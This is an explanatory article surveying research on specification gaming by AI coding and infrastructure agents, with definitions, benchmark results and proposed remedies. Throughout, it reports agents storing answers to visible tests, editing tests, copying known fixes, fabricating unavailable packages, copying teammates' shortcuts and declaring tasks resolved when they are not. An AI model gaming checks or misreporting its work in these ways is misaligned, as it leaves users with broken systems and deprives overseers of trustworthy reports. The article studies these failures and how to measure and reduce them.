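# Specification gaming by AI agents in code and infrastructure tasks

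## What is specification gaming in software work, and what does it put off?

In software work, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands or change a live system. A person or a program then decides whether the job is done, usually from a quick check, such as whether the tests pass, the deployment succeeds or an alarm has cleared. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of the request, or that quick check, but misses what the requester wanted. It often puts off harm or extra work until after the job has been accepted. For example, a change can pass today but leave behind a security hole, a repair that fails at the next restart, or a defect that another developer finds months later.

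### From request to hand-over

The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it tools and prompts and determines when its work is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, a local software agent (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), both package a model this way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the phases blending into one another. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a "like" button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works. In this simplest arrangement, the loop stops when the agent judges that it has finished or needs more information, so the agent is the first to judge its own work.

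A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The agent can see visible tests while it works, but evaluators withhold held-out tests to check whether the work generalises. A pull request is a code change that its author submits for review before it enters the main code. A maintainer is responsible for the project and decides which changes to merge. Continuous integration is a service that rebuilds the software and reruns its tests whenever someone proposes a change.

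Agents also operate the systems that software runs on. In infrastructure as code, text files describe servers, networks and permissions, and tools turn those files into running systems. An edit to one file can therefore expose a database to the internet. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software keeps the many parts of an application running and restarts those that fail. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built a chat application with 35 such parts, including servers, databases, caches and queues, for the repair experiments in *Incident-Arena*.

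The acceptance check is whatever is used at hand-over to decide that the work is done, such as a test suite, a health check, an alarm clearing or a reviewer's approval. If a reviewer accepts work that is wrong, the result is a false success.

### Where the terms come from

The worry predates AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997, gave Goodhart's law its now-familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A passing test suite is such a measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) lists passing unit tests, a proxy for working code, among the proxies developers use to train models.

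In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the AI version as behaviour that meets "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and warned that slight misspecifications matter more with better algorithms, which find solutions that weaker ones miss. They also conceded that no objective line separates a gamed solution, such as the flipped block, from a brilliant one, such as Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol.

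Strictly, reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the score that developers use to train or evaluate a model. Many papers use the term for all gaming of checks, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. It describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent does something valid under the scoring rules that defeats their purpose. In the second, the scoring is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. A test suite that doesn't check whether customer data survives is a flawed reward. Letting the agent edit the tests is a gap in the environment, which better tests would not close.

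The idea of deferred work has a separate history from specification gaming. Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. He was partly defending the practice. A little debt speeds development as long as programmers promptly repay it with a rewrite, and the time they spend on not-quite-right code is the interest. He also noted that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. Technical debt now means the future work created by a change that meets an immediate need.

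### A check now, a cost later

Two changes can both pass an acceptance check even though one of them will cause trouble next month. A process that selects agents on that result alone, such as a training run that reinforces high scores or a buyer comparing scores, cannot favor the agent that wrote the sound change. If the troublesome change also takes less work or passes more reliably, selection tends to favor it. An agent may still avoid the later trouble for reasons unrelated to the check, such as an explicit instruction or habits learned from careful human code.

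Suppose an online shop puts each new order on a queue, a software waiting list. Worker programs take orders off the queue, charge the customer and notify the warehouse, and an alarm sounds when more than 1,000 orders are waiting. One night the worker programs stop. By the time an agent receives the request "clear the queue alarm", 40,000 orders are waiting and 200 more arrive every minute.

The agent can empty the queue, which clears the alarm almost at once but deletes the orders. AWS's *Purging messages from an queue using the Amazon SQS console* states that emptying a queue takes up to 60 seconds and that nobody can retrieve the deleted messages. The agent can instead repair the workers and let them process the backlog. If they process 600 orders a minute, the queue shrinks by 400 a minute and the alarm clears after about 98 minutes, with no orders lost. A check of the alarm two minutes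 after the repair would therefore fail the agent that saved the orders and pass the one that deleted 40,000 of them.

A quiet alarm does not show that the fault is fixed. If the workers are still down, an emptied queue takes five minutes to grow back to 1,000, and any check during that time will pass even though the shop cannot process any orders.

Some published evaluations have used a check of this sort. Fu and colleagues point out that ITBench, an earlier set of repair tasks, counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. Their own grader tests whether the repair is durable. It keeps traffic running for three minutes after the agent has finished, restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and confirms that protected data is intact, so shortcuts such as flushing a queue do not pass. Some agents in these trials made the correct fix but failed because they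 declared the job done while a backlog was still draining.

### Four cases that look alike

An agent can behave in very different ways and still hand over its work with the alarm quiet. It may have manipulated the check, for example by raising the alarm's threshold until 40,000 waiting orders no longer set it off. In code, the equivalent is altering the tests. Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies by the act, so weakening a test counts regardless of the outcome, while an agent that only reads the test files has done nothing wrong.

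Or the agent may have carried out the literal request and omitted a requirement that nobody wrote down. A shopkeeper who asks an agent to clear the queue alarm would hardly think to add that it should keep the orders. Operators have many such expectations. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task drawn from an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt host no longer matched the registry used to verify it. Strong attempts restored trust and data retrieval and passed 14 of 15 checks, but left the marker for an open incident in place. Users could have worked normally, but the operators would not have considered the incident over.

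Stopping early and reporting success is a separate behavior. For example, the workers restart, the count dips from 40,000 to 39,000, and the agent writes "resolved". Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, has a category for agents that claim tests passed when the visible record contains no passing run. It logs these claims but doesn't count them in its reward-hacking verdicts.

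Last, the agent may simply be wrong. To test whether a report alone could get past their grader, Fu and colleagues had an outside process break a database again about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. These reports were false, but each followed a test write that had succeeded just before the fault returned, so the agent had some evidence for it.

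Whether all of this counts as specification gaming depends on the definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it only by behaviour and outcome, so their definition, read literally, covers an ordinary bug that no test caught. That is too broad to be much use for auditing agents. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) record a violation only if there is evidence of three things: a concrete mechanism for bypassing the evaluation or misrepresenting the work, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a bearing on the grade. They call a pass merely unearned if it does not reflect the intended capability but lacks that evidence. Their rule excludes honest bugs but will also miss gaming that leaves no evidence.

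### What could tell them apart

The richest evidence is the transcript, which records the agent's actions, the tools' output and often the model's written reasoning. Two passing runs from Luo and colleagues' audit show how it helps. In one, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and produced an output tuned to match them, using a constant that nothing in the task justified. In the other, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing one. Both agents got credit they had not earned, but only the first transcript shows a method aimed at the grade.

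Other transcripts are harder to classify. One agent fetched a web page about famous artworks and received only the beginning, but then stated a work's exact place in the article's list and claimed to have verified everything. Luo and colleagues thought the agent had probably fabricated these details, but they did not record a violation because nothing connected the claims to a known weakness in the grading. Two of the researchers also independently sorted 39 transcripts into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. They disagreed on 8, and one was consistently harsher.

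The agent's report to the user is informative mainly when compared with the transcript. An agent that writes "I emptied the queue and the orders are lost" has done damage but disclosed it, so the shop can start contacting customers that night. If the transcript shows 39,000 orders still waiting when the agent wrote "resolved", the report misrepresents what the agent had seen. A false report that follows a successful test, as in the database runs, suggests overconfidence.

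A third source of evidence is how the agent behaves once someone states the rule. If it emptied an order queue because it missed an unwritten requirement, it should keep the orders when told that none may be lost. If it empties the queue anyway, ignorance of the requirement is a poor explanation. In experiments, stating the rule helps only partly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted detectable shortcuts in puzzles such as Wordle and gave five models instructions that ranged from the bare rules of the game to an explicit ban on hacking. Stricter wording reduced the hacking but did not end it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that set up software projects and were told not to replace missing dependencies, the outside components that a program needs. In a 2025 test by the evaluator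 METR, which Rogero reproduces, adding the line "Please do not cheat" left the share of gamed attempts unchanged at 80 percent.

Agents that keep breaking a stated rule aren't necessarily doing so knowingly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* suggests that making the rule more visible may help, which would make sense if some agents had lost track of it.

Problems that surface in later work are weaker evidence of specification gaming than any of these. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks on real Python projects. In one sequence, the agent's first change split its input into lines in a way that failed held-out tests, which the agent never saw. On the next task it reused its faulty logic and failed, although the same agent solved that task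 when it started from the human developers' code. Pan and colleagues call this an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of earlier behaviour already fails in the code from which the next task starts. They distinguish it from code debt, where the code may pass its tests but is harder to build on. The agent wrote a bug and then built on it, and nothing in the case suggests that it was trying to pass a check instead of doing the task. People also knowingly leave work for later without gaming anything, as when a team follows Cunningham's advice and ships a rough version with the rewrite already scheduled.

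Gaming sometimes leaves no problem for later. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that passed a coding task by copying the developers' later fix from the project's version history. A maintainer who merged that code would have received the real solution. But the agent didn't earn the pass, because the task was meant to test whether it could write the fix itself.

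## How can an agent pass the tests without building what was asked?

A test checks what a program does with one input and doesn't check any others. Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers and supplies two tests: 2 and 5 should give 5, and 1 and 9 should give 9. A function that always returns its second number passes both. So does a function that stores the two answers and never compares the numbers. A third test, in which 7 and 3 should give 7, catches the first function, but the second can pass by storing one more answer. Adding more tests doesn't remove the problem, because a wrong program can store the answers to all of them.

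Most programs that pass the tests without doing what was asked are contrived, and someone trying to write the function properly is unlikely to produce one by accident. The risk is higher when the author keeps revising the code until the tests pass, as coding agents usually do, because each revision has to satisfy only the tests.

### Code that fits the tests

Researchers saw this problem before language models could write software. Early program-repair tools generated candidate patches (small code changes) and kept the ones that passed a project's tests. According to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), Qi and colleagues reported in 2015 that 92 to 98 percent of these patches from three such tools were overfitted, meaning they passed every test the developers had supplied but were not a good general fix for the bug. Searching for any patch that passed was enough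 to produce this result, even though the tools had no representation of what the developers wanted and so could not have deliberately ignored it.

Language models produce such patches too. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Users had reported that administration pages displayed structured data in Python's notation instead of the JSON format, with the wrong quotation marks. The model's first patch failed a test that another tool had generated from the bug report. Its revised patch converted each value to JSON and showed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. It passed because the generated test checked only one well-formed value. The developers' own test, which the model never saw, included a value that had no valid JSON form but should still have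 appeared on the page. The revised patch would have shown an administrator an empty field instead.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first try, but 50 of them (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. A separate system had written those patches without using the generated test, so fitting to it cannot explain the failures. In the remaining 220 cases, Ahmed and colleagues let the model revise its work in response to the test. Another 22 patches then passed, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. These cases were harder from the start, and some of the generated tests were poor. The study did not try to separate failures caused by poor tests from those caused by poor code. Still, a pass after revision was much weaker evidence of correct code than a pass on the first try. Hiding the text of the test and telling the model only whether it had passed did not help,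 since 13 of 18 such passes failed the hidden tests.

Both models in that study are old, but *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) still found frequent overfitting in a comparison that included GPT-5.

### Features that work alone and fail together

When an agent writes a whole system instead of fixing a bug in a few lines, the parts can pass their tests and still not work together in many more ways. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 programming tasks. They range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution takes about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

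Each task has a written specification, visible tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine features. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. In the database task, the visible tests separately check whether the program can select rows, join two tables, group results and filter groups. A held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification states that the system will face such combined use, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so the task is possible.

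The measure is a subtraction:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The database task has 15 visible and 11 held-out tests. A program that passes all the visible tests but only 4 of the held-out tests scores 100 percent on the first set and 36 percent on the second, a gap of 64 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in all: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several mostly Chinese models. An outer program repeatedly asked each agent for improvements and used the visible score to guide the search. Visible scores were close to perfect for nearly every combination, while held-out scores varied widely. The average gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

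The gap grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it was over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones divide into independent parts.

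Models that scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. More rounds of improvement did not reliably close it, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

Zhao and colleagues then read a sample of the programs. One agent's database scored 100 percent on the visible tests and 35 percent on the held-out ones. It handled each kind of query in a separate piece of code, and the pieces did not share information about the tables. Features that worked individually could therefore fail when combined, which a customer who tried them one by one would not notice. For example, if a query joined employees to their departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code could not find the column that the join had added.

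In the most extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and delivered a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table scored 97 percent on those tests and 0 percent on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the held-out ones. The search program selected only on visible test scores, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table.

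### Is a gap evidence of gaming?

Zhao and colleagues define the gap as a measure of reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets, and any shortfall means the agent gamed the visible tests. It is reasonable to expect a correct program to pass both sets, but a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean gaming, because ordinary bugs can also cause one.

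An agent can score much lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without gaming anything. Suppose it writes every feature in good faith and fixes every failure in the visible tests, so its visible score is 100 percent. If each feature works in 80 percent of the situations its own test did not cover, and the failures are independent, a held-out test that combines three features passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The gap between the two scores is then 49 points. It grows to 67 points if the held-out tests combine five features.

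The same arithmetic could produce both main trends without any difference in the inclination to game. If larger systems have more parts that must work together, their gaps will be larger. If a stronger model's features work in 95 percent of new situations instead of 80 percent, its gap on three-feature tests falls to 14 points.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' own findings support this reading. They say the agent that built the database with separate query handlers was not deliberately hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare across the programs they classified. They also tried adding tests that combine features to the visible set. If agents had just been neglecting whatever the tests left out, this should have helped nearly everywhere. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although with 11 held-out tests that is only about three tests. On the C compiler it rose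 by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the combinations being hard to build.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under human guidance for a different project, whose developers never used the SpecBench tests. That compiler scored 97.8 percent on the visible set and 83.3 percent on the held-out set, so a gap of at least 14.5 points can arise on this task without any fitting to the visible tests. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the compiler accepting invalid programs it should have rejected. The developers had worked from a large standard suite that contains only valid programs, so their tests could not catch this defect. The defect is real, but it is hardly evidence of gaming. Autonomous agents using one of the search methods had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, but the comparison cannot show how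 much of the difference comes from gaming and how much from weaker engineering.

A small gap does not guarantee quality either. A program that fails every test in both sets has no gap, and some compiler runs ended that way. The real compiler that the search discarded had a gap of 10 points but failed more than half of the tests.

The gap is therefore best read as the amount by which the visible tests overstate how well a program works, which a buyer needs to know whatever the cause. Showing that an agent gamed the tests requires other evidence, such as the table of stored answers in the code. In *EvilGenie* (2025), held-out tests added little to what a language model judge could detect. The planted shortcuts of Roth and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about cause because only an agent that takes one triggers the detector.

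### A working demo and a missing library

Held-out tests of behaviour can also miss the problem completely if the code behaves correctly but is in the wrong place. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked agents to recreate a Microsoft data table, built with the web framework React, in Angular, a rival framework. The result had to be a component library, a package of ready-made parts that other developers import into their own applications. The agents were told to write the parts as reusable building blocks, "not as monolithic demos".

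A library has no page to click on, so the researchers ran their 222 tests in a browser against a small demonstration page that was supposed to import the library and show it working. An agent with access to the tests could run them as often as it liked, but saw only each test's name and whether the test had passed. A correct library would have passed all 222.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it had access and a warning to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had access but not the warning or some of the other guidance. The researchers then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation.

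| Model | No tests | Tests with warning | Tests without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | 165–189 | 222 | 222 |
| Runs with unused or missing library functions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148–173 | 161–222 | 221–222 |
| Runs with unused or missing library functions | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with gaps in their behaviour. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of those the page did some or all of the library's work. In some of these, the library contained a sorting function that the page never called, and in others it contained no sorting function. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests and finished in about nine minutes with a real library that passed 161 of them.

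Ma and colleagues checked that a function was unused by disabling it and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change cut the number of passing tests from 29 to 17. Disabling the twelve functions they had classed as present but unused never changed the test results.

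The sorting or selection code in one of these libraries would be either missing or untested by the 222 tests, and a developer who imported the library would not have learned this from the hand-over message. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its hand-over message listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing.

Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test" rather than cheating or reward hacking, because the tests were sound and the agents could not read their source code. It is a clear case of specification gaming under the broader definition of Krakovna and colleagues, since the work passed the tests but did not deliver the requested result. The work also violated the letter of the request, which explicitly ruled out a demo.

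It is less clear whether the agents knew what they were doing. One of them wrote while planning that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library had no selection, sorting or resizing, so it seems to have left these out on purpose. But the agents' confident closing messages could mean that they had lost track of where they had put the working code. Ma and colleagues leave both readings open.

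This is one task with two models and three runs in each cell, so the proportions are weak evidence about other work. The results also don't show that agents do better without tests. Four of Claude's six runs with tests produced a library that the page actually used and that passed all 222 tests, far more than any of its runs without tests passed. But none of Claude's runs with tests included the agent's own tests or the file needed to publish the package, while each run without tests included that file and 10 or 11 files of its own tests.

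### Looking for an existing answer

An agent can also pass the tests by finding a solution someone else wrote. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that developers of real projects fixed long ago, so the agent may be able to find the fix in the project's history or on the internet. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, audited runs on the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

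The drop is smaller than the 63 percent might suggest. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of Opus's original 87.1, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without looking up the answer.

On public benchmarks, agents may look for answers only because they recognise the problem or know that a fix exists. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading coding models on unseen problems, in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to obtain it by searching the project's records and the rest of the machine for an existing fix or the hidden tests. Because no attempt could succeed, the study measures how often agents look for answers, not how much they gain by looking.

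The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. This fits an agent that searches when its own work stalls. Cursor's audit shows a different pattern, perhaps because the public fixes were so easy to reach. The agent may also search more on hard problems because they take longer, which gives it more steps in which to search. Gui attributes the attempts to training on tasks that leaked their answers.

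"Nearly every model" could have looked for the answer even if each did so rarely. A model with a 5 percent chance of looking in each run would have about a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 60 runs. The models also differed in how often they searched and how far they went. Some searches may have been ordinary engineering, since developers often use the same command to read a project's history and learn why the code is the way it is.

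Cheating can also leave a benchmark's results almost unchanged. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran fourteen models on long engineering tasks, with 208 trials each (2,912 in all), and allowed the agents to search a fixed snapshot of the web. Setting the score to zero wherever an intentional exploit had reached the graded work changed the results of only eight trials, because the other trials with such exploits had already scored zero. No model's rank changed. The count of eight understates how often agents tried to cheat, since it excludes every exploit that earned nothing.

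## What do agents do when the task cannot be done as asked?

Held-out scores leave it unclear whether an agent gamed the tests or wrote ordinary bugs, but a task with no correct solution removes much of that doubt. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, but one of its tests requires it to return 3 when given 7 and 3. Only an incorrect function can pass that test, so a full pass shows that the agent departed from the request, whatever it intended.

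This reasoning holds only if the agent knows that the request takes priority over the test. An agent told only to make the tests pass might reasonably conclude that the developer wants 3. A failing test is also harder to interpret than a passing one, because an agent that reports the contradiction and an agent that runs out of time both leave it failing. Most real tasks can be done, so how often an agent games impossible tasks is weak evidence of how often it games ordinary ones.

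### A test that contradicts the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced this design for coding agents. It used tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real projects. A language model changed the expected value in one test or added a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents had instructions to put the written specification first.

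With a single value changed, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the puzzles. The SWE-bench agents also had more tools, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

Stricter instructions reduced gaming much more on the puzzles than on the real projects in SWE-bench. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 gamed 92 percent of the puzzles under a loose prompt, but 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A similar change on SWE-bench lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the agent hand the task to a human, which ended the run, lowered it to 9 percent. That option reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These models are now old, but later experiments have repeatedly used the same two remedies, a clear rule and a way to stop.

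### A package the agent cannot install

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Robin Matter of Uppsala University applied the idea to agents that set up software projects. Such an agent installs the packages a project needs and runs the project's tests to confirm that the setup works. Matter built four small projects, each needing a package the agent could not legitimately get. One package was on a private server that required a password, and another was on a server reachable only from a company's own network. A vendor supplied the third through its own channel, for example after registration. The fourth was on a server whose security certificate the agent's machine did not trust.

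The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or altered the tests, and Matter counted either as fabrication. It counted all other outcomes, including honest refusals, stalls and timeouts, as no fabrication. A replacement can let the tests run without doing anything the real package does, so the next person to use the project may find that it doesn't work.

Matter first used two existing harnesses, Repo2Run and SetupX. Nearly every agent fabricated the package, and the harnesses marked most of these runs as successful. Repo2Run checks only that the testing software can find the tests, so it would accept a project whose tests all fail.

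When Matter removed a component from three real projects and a public copy existed, the agent in SetupX looked for the right component and recovered it each time. In a fourth project, the tests required a secret key the agent could not access. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match.

No rule had forbidden this, and programmers often write stand-ins for unavailable components so they can run tests. Matter therefore added a rule that banned replacements and told the agent to report that the setup was impossible. With this rule in the prompt, SetupX running the model Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without it. Of the other 9 runs, 5 ended in a refusal and 4 ran out of steps.

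Putting the rule in the project's documentation had less effect. Agents fabricated in 21 of 24 runs, against 24 of 24 when the same file held neutral text, a difference that could easily be chance. Many agents never opened the file. Matter then showed the file to every agent at the first step, and 9 of 12 still fabricated. In the comparison group, which had the rule in its prompt, all 12 fabricated. That result fits poorly with the earlier 15 of 24 and suggests that the effect of a prompt rule varies too much to measure with a dozen or two runs.

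Some of these agents remembered the rule. One cited it twice in its written reasoning, then decided that writing the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround" and created it in the same step. Another quoted the rule, concluded that it should report failure, and then reconsidered. Written reasoning does not always reveal why a model acts, but forgetting the rule is a poor explanation for runs like these.

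### A way to stop and report

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Francesca Gomez tested whether agents would report a faulty test if they had a tool for doing so. Her nine programming problems were solvable, but their checkers rejected some valid answers or relied on wrong data. A pass was therefore not proof of gaming, so Gomez counted a run as gaming if the agent edited the test files or stored answers instead of computing them.

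Eight models each made 45 attempts under every condition. With no intervention, agents gamed the tests in 23.6 percent of attempts. A brief instruction in the prompt lowered this to 16.9 percent, the reporting tool to 15.0 percent, and a written policy against gaming to 9.7 percent. With both the policy and the tool, the rate was 5.3 percent, and six of the eight models never gamed a test. The other two were Gemini models from Google, one of which gamed more often with the policy or the tool alone than with neither. The share of problems that agents solved correctly hardly changed, from 50.6 to 52.5 percent, so agents did not game less simply by giving up.

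The baseline is higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because Gomez excluded six that gamed less than 8 percent of runs in a trial. A run could also count as gamed even if its solution was correct. Across the four main conditions, 70 of the 193 gamed runs included both a correct solution and an edited test file. In some of these, the agent may have been fixing a broken test, which a maintainer might welcome if the agent mentioned it.

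Agents often left such problems out of their submitted answers. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the testing setup in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213. When the reporting tool was available, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning correctly identified the defect in 38.2 percent of runs, and adding the agents' reports raised this to 48.3 percent. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. But the tool's instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of that advice.

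Matter then reused Gomez's tool and policy in a purpose-built harness with a simpler prompt. Each model had 16 runs across two impossible projects, and the table shows in how many of them the model fabricated a package.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against gaming | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
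| Policy that also bans replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| The same policy and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct ban, reporting tool, and a run that ends when the agent reports | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a rule. The general policy mentioned fake data but not fake packages, and explicitly banning fake packages made a large difference once the agent could also report failure. Qwen also needed a way to end the run. With only the direct ban, it fabricated in 3 of 16 runs and kept working until it ran out of steps in the other 13. When a report ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs and ran out of steps in one.

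The samples are small. An agent that fabricates in one run out of six would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 16 runs without fabricating, and the difference between Qwen's 3 and 0 could be random. But the remedy did not make agents refuse work they could do, because they correctly set up a third, solvable project in every run.

The remedy worked in the existing harnesses only after further changes. Those harnesses read the agent's commands from its written replies, and Matter at first added reporting as one more written command. Qwen still fabricated in all 16 runs with Repo2Run and in 7 of 16 with SetupX. Matter then turned every action, including reporting, into a tool that Qwen could call directly. Qwen stopped fabricating in SetupX and reported the problem in every run, but it still fabricated in 13 of 16 runs with Repo2Run. It stopped there only after Matter replaced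 the prompt, which stressed passing the tests, and removed a reminder to pass them that had appeared after every step. Because Matter made both changes together, either could be responsible.

### When another agent's shortcut has passed

A clear rule and a way to stop may not be enough if the agent can see that someone else's shortcut worked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) fixed the design and predictions of 17 experiments in advance, then ran them with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, which had stopped fabricating packages under Matter's strictest conditions. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles with one faulty test. All were told not to write code that treated the test inputs specially, and to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7 percent broke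 the rule.

Vaid also placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94 percent took one themselves, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

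That contrast probably exaggerates the influence of the record. The shortcuts in it came from live teammates, and a puzzle on which one agent took a shortcut would tend to be one on which the others did too. In a cleaner test, Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted shortcuts in them. Going from none to one raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

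The 44 percent is surprising for a model that rarely broke the rule when working alone. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence took the shortcut in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence took it in 4 of 68. Describing the acceptance check was enough to start the gaming, even when agents had nothing to copy.

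Agents often used shortcuts even after seeing them rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of them in the record broke the rule. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender. Agents may have used rejected shortcuts because they could still see a method that passes the test.

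Warnings worked best before a shortcut was labelled as accepted in the record. When the record had no labels and contained one shortcut, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule. That number fell to 12 after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Among agents that had been warned, 82 percent took the shortcut when it was labelled as accepted, compared with 20 percent when it had no label. A note beside the honest agent's code in the record, instead of in the chat, made almost no difference.

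Exposure also affected later work, but mainly within the same conversation. There, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted shortcut broke the rule on a new puzzle with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one puzzle, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On a second puzzle, none of 3,055 agents broke the rule, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

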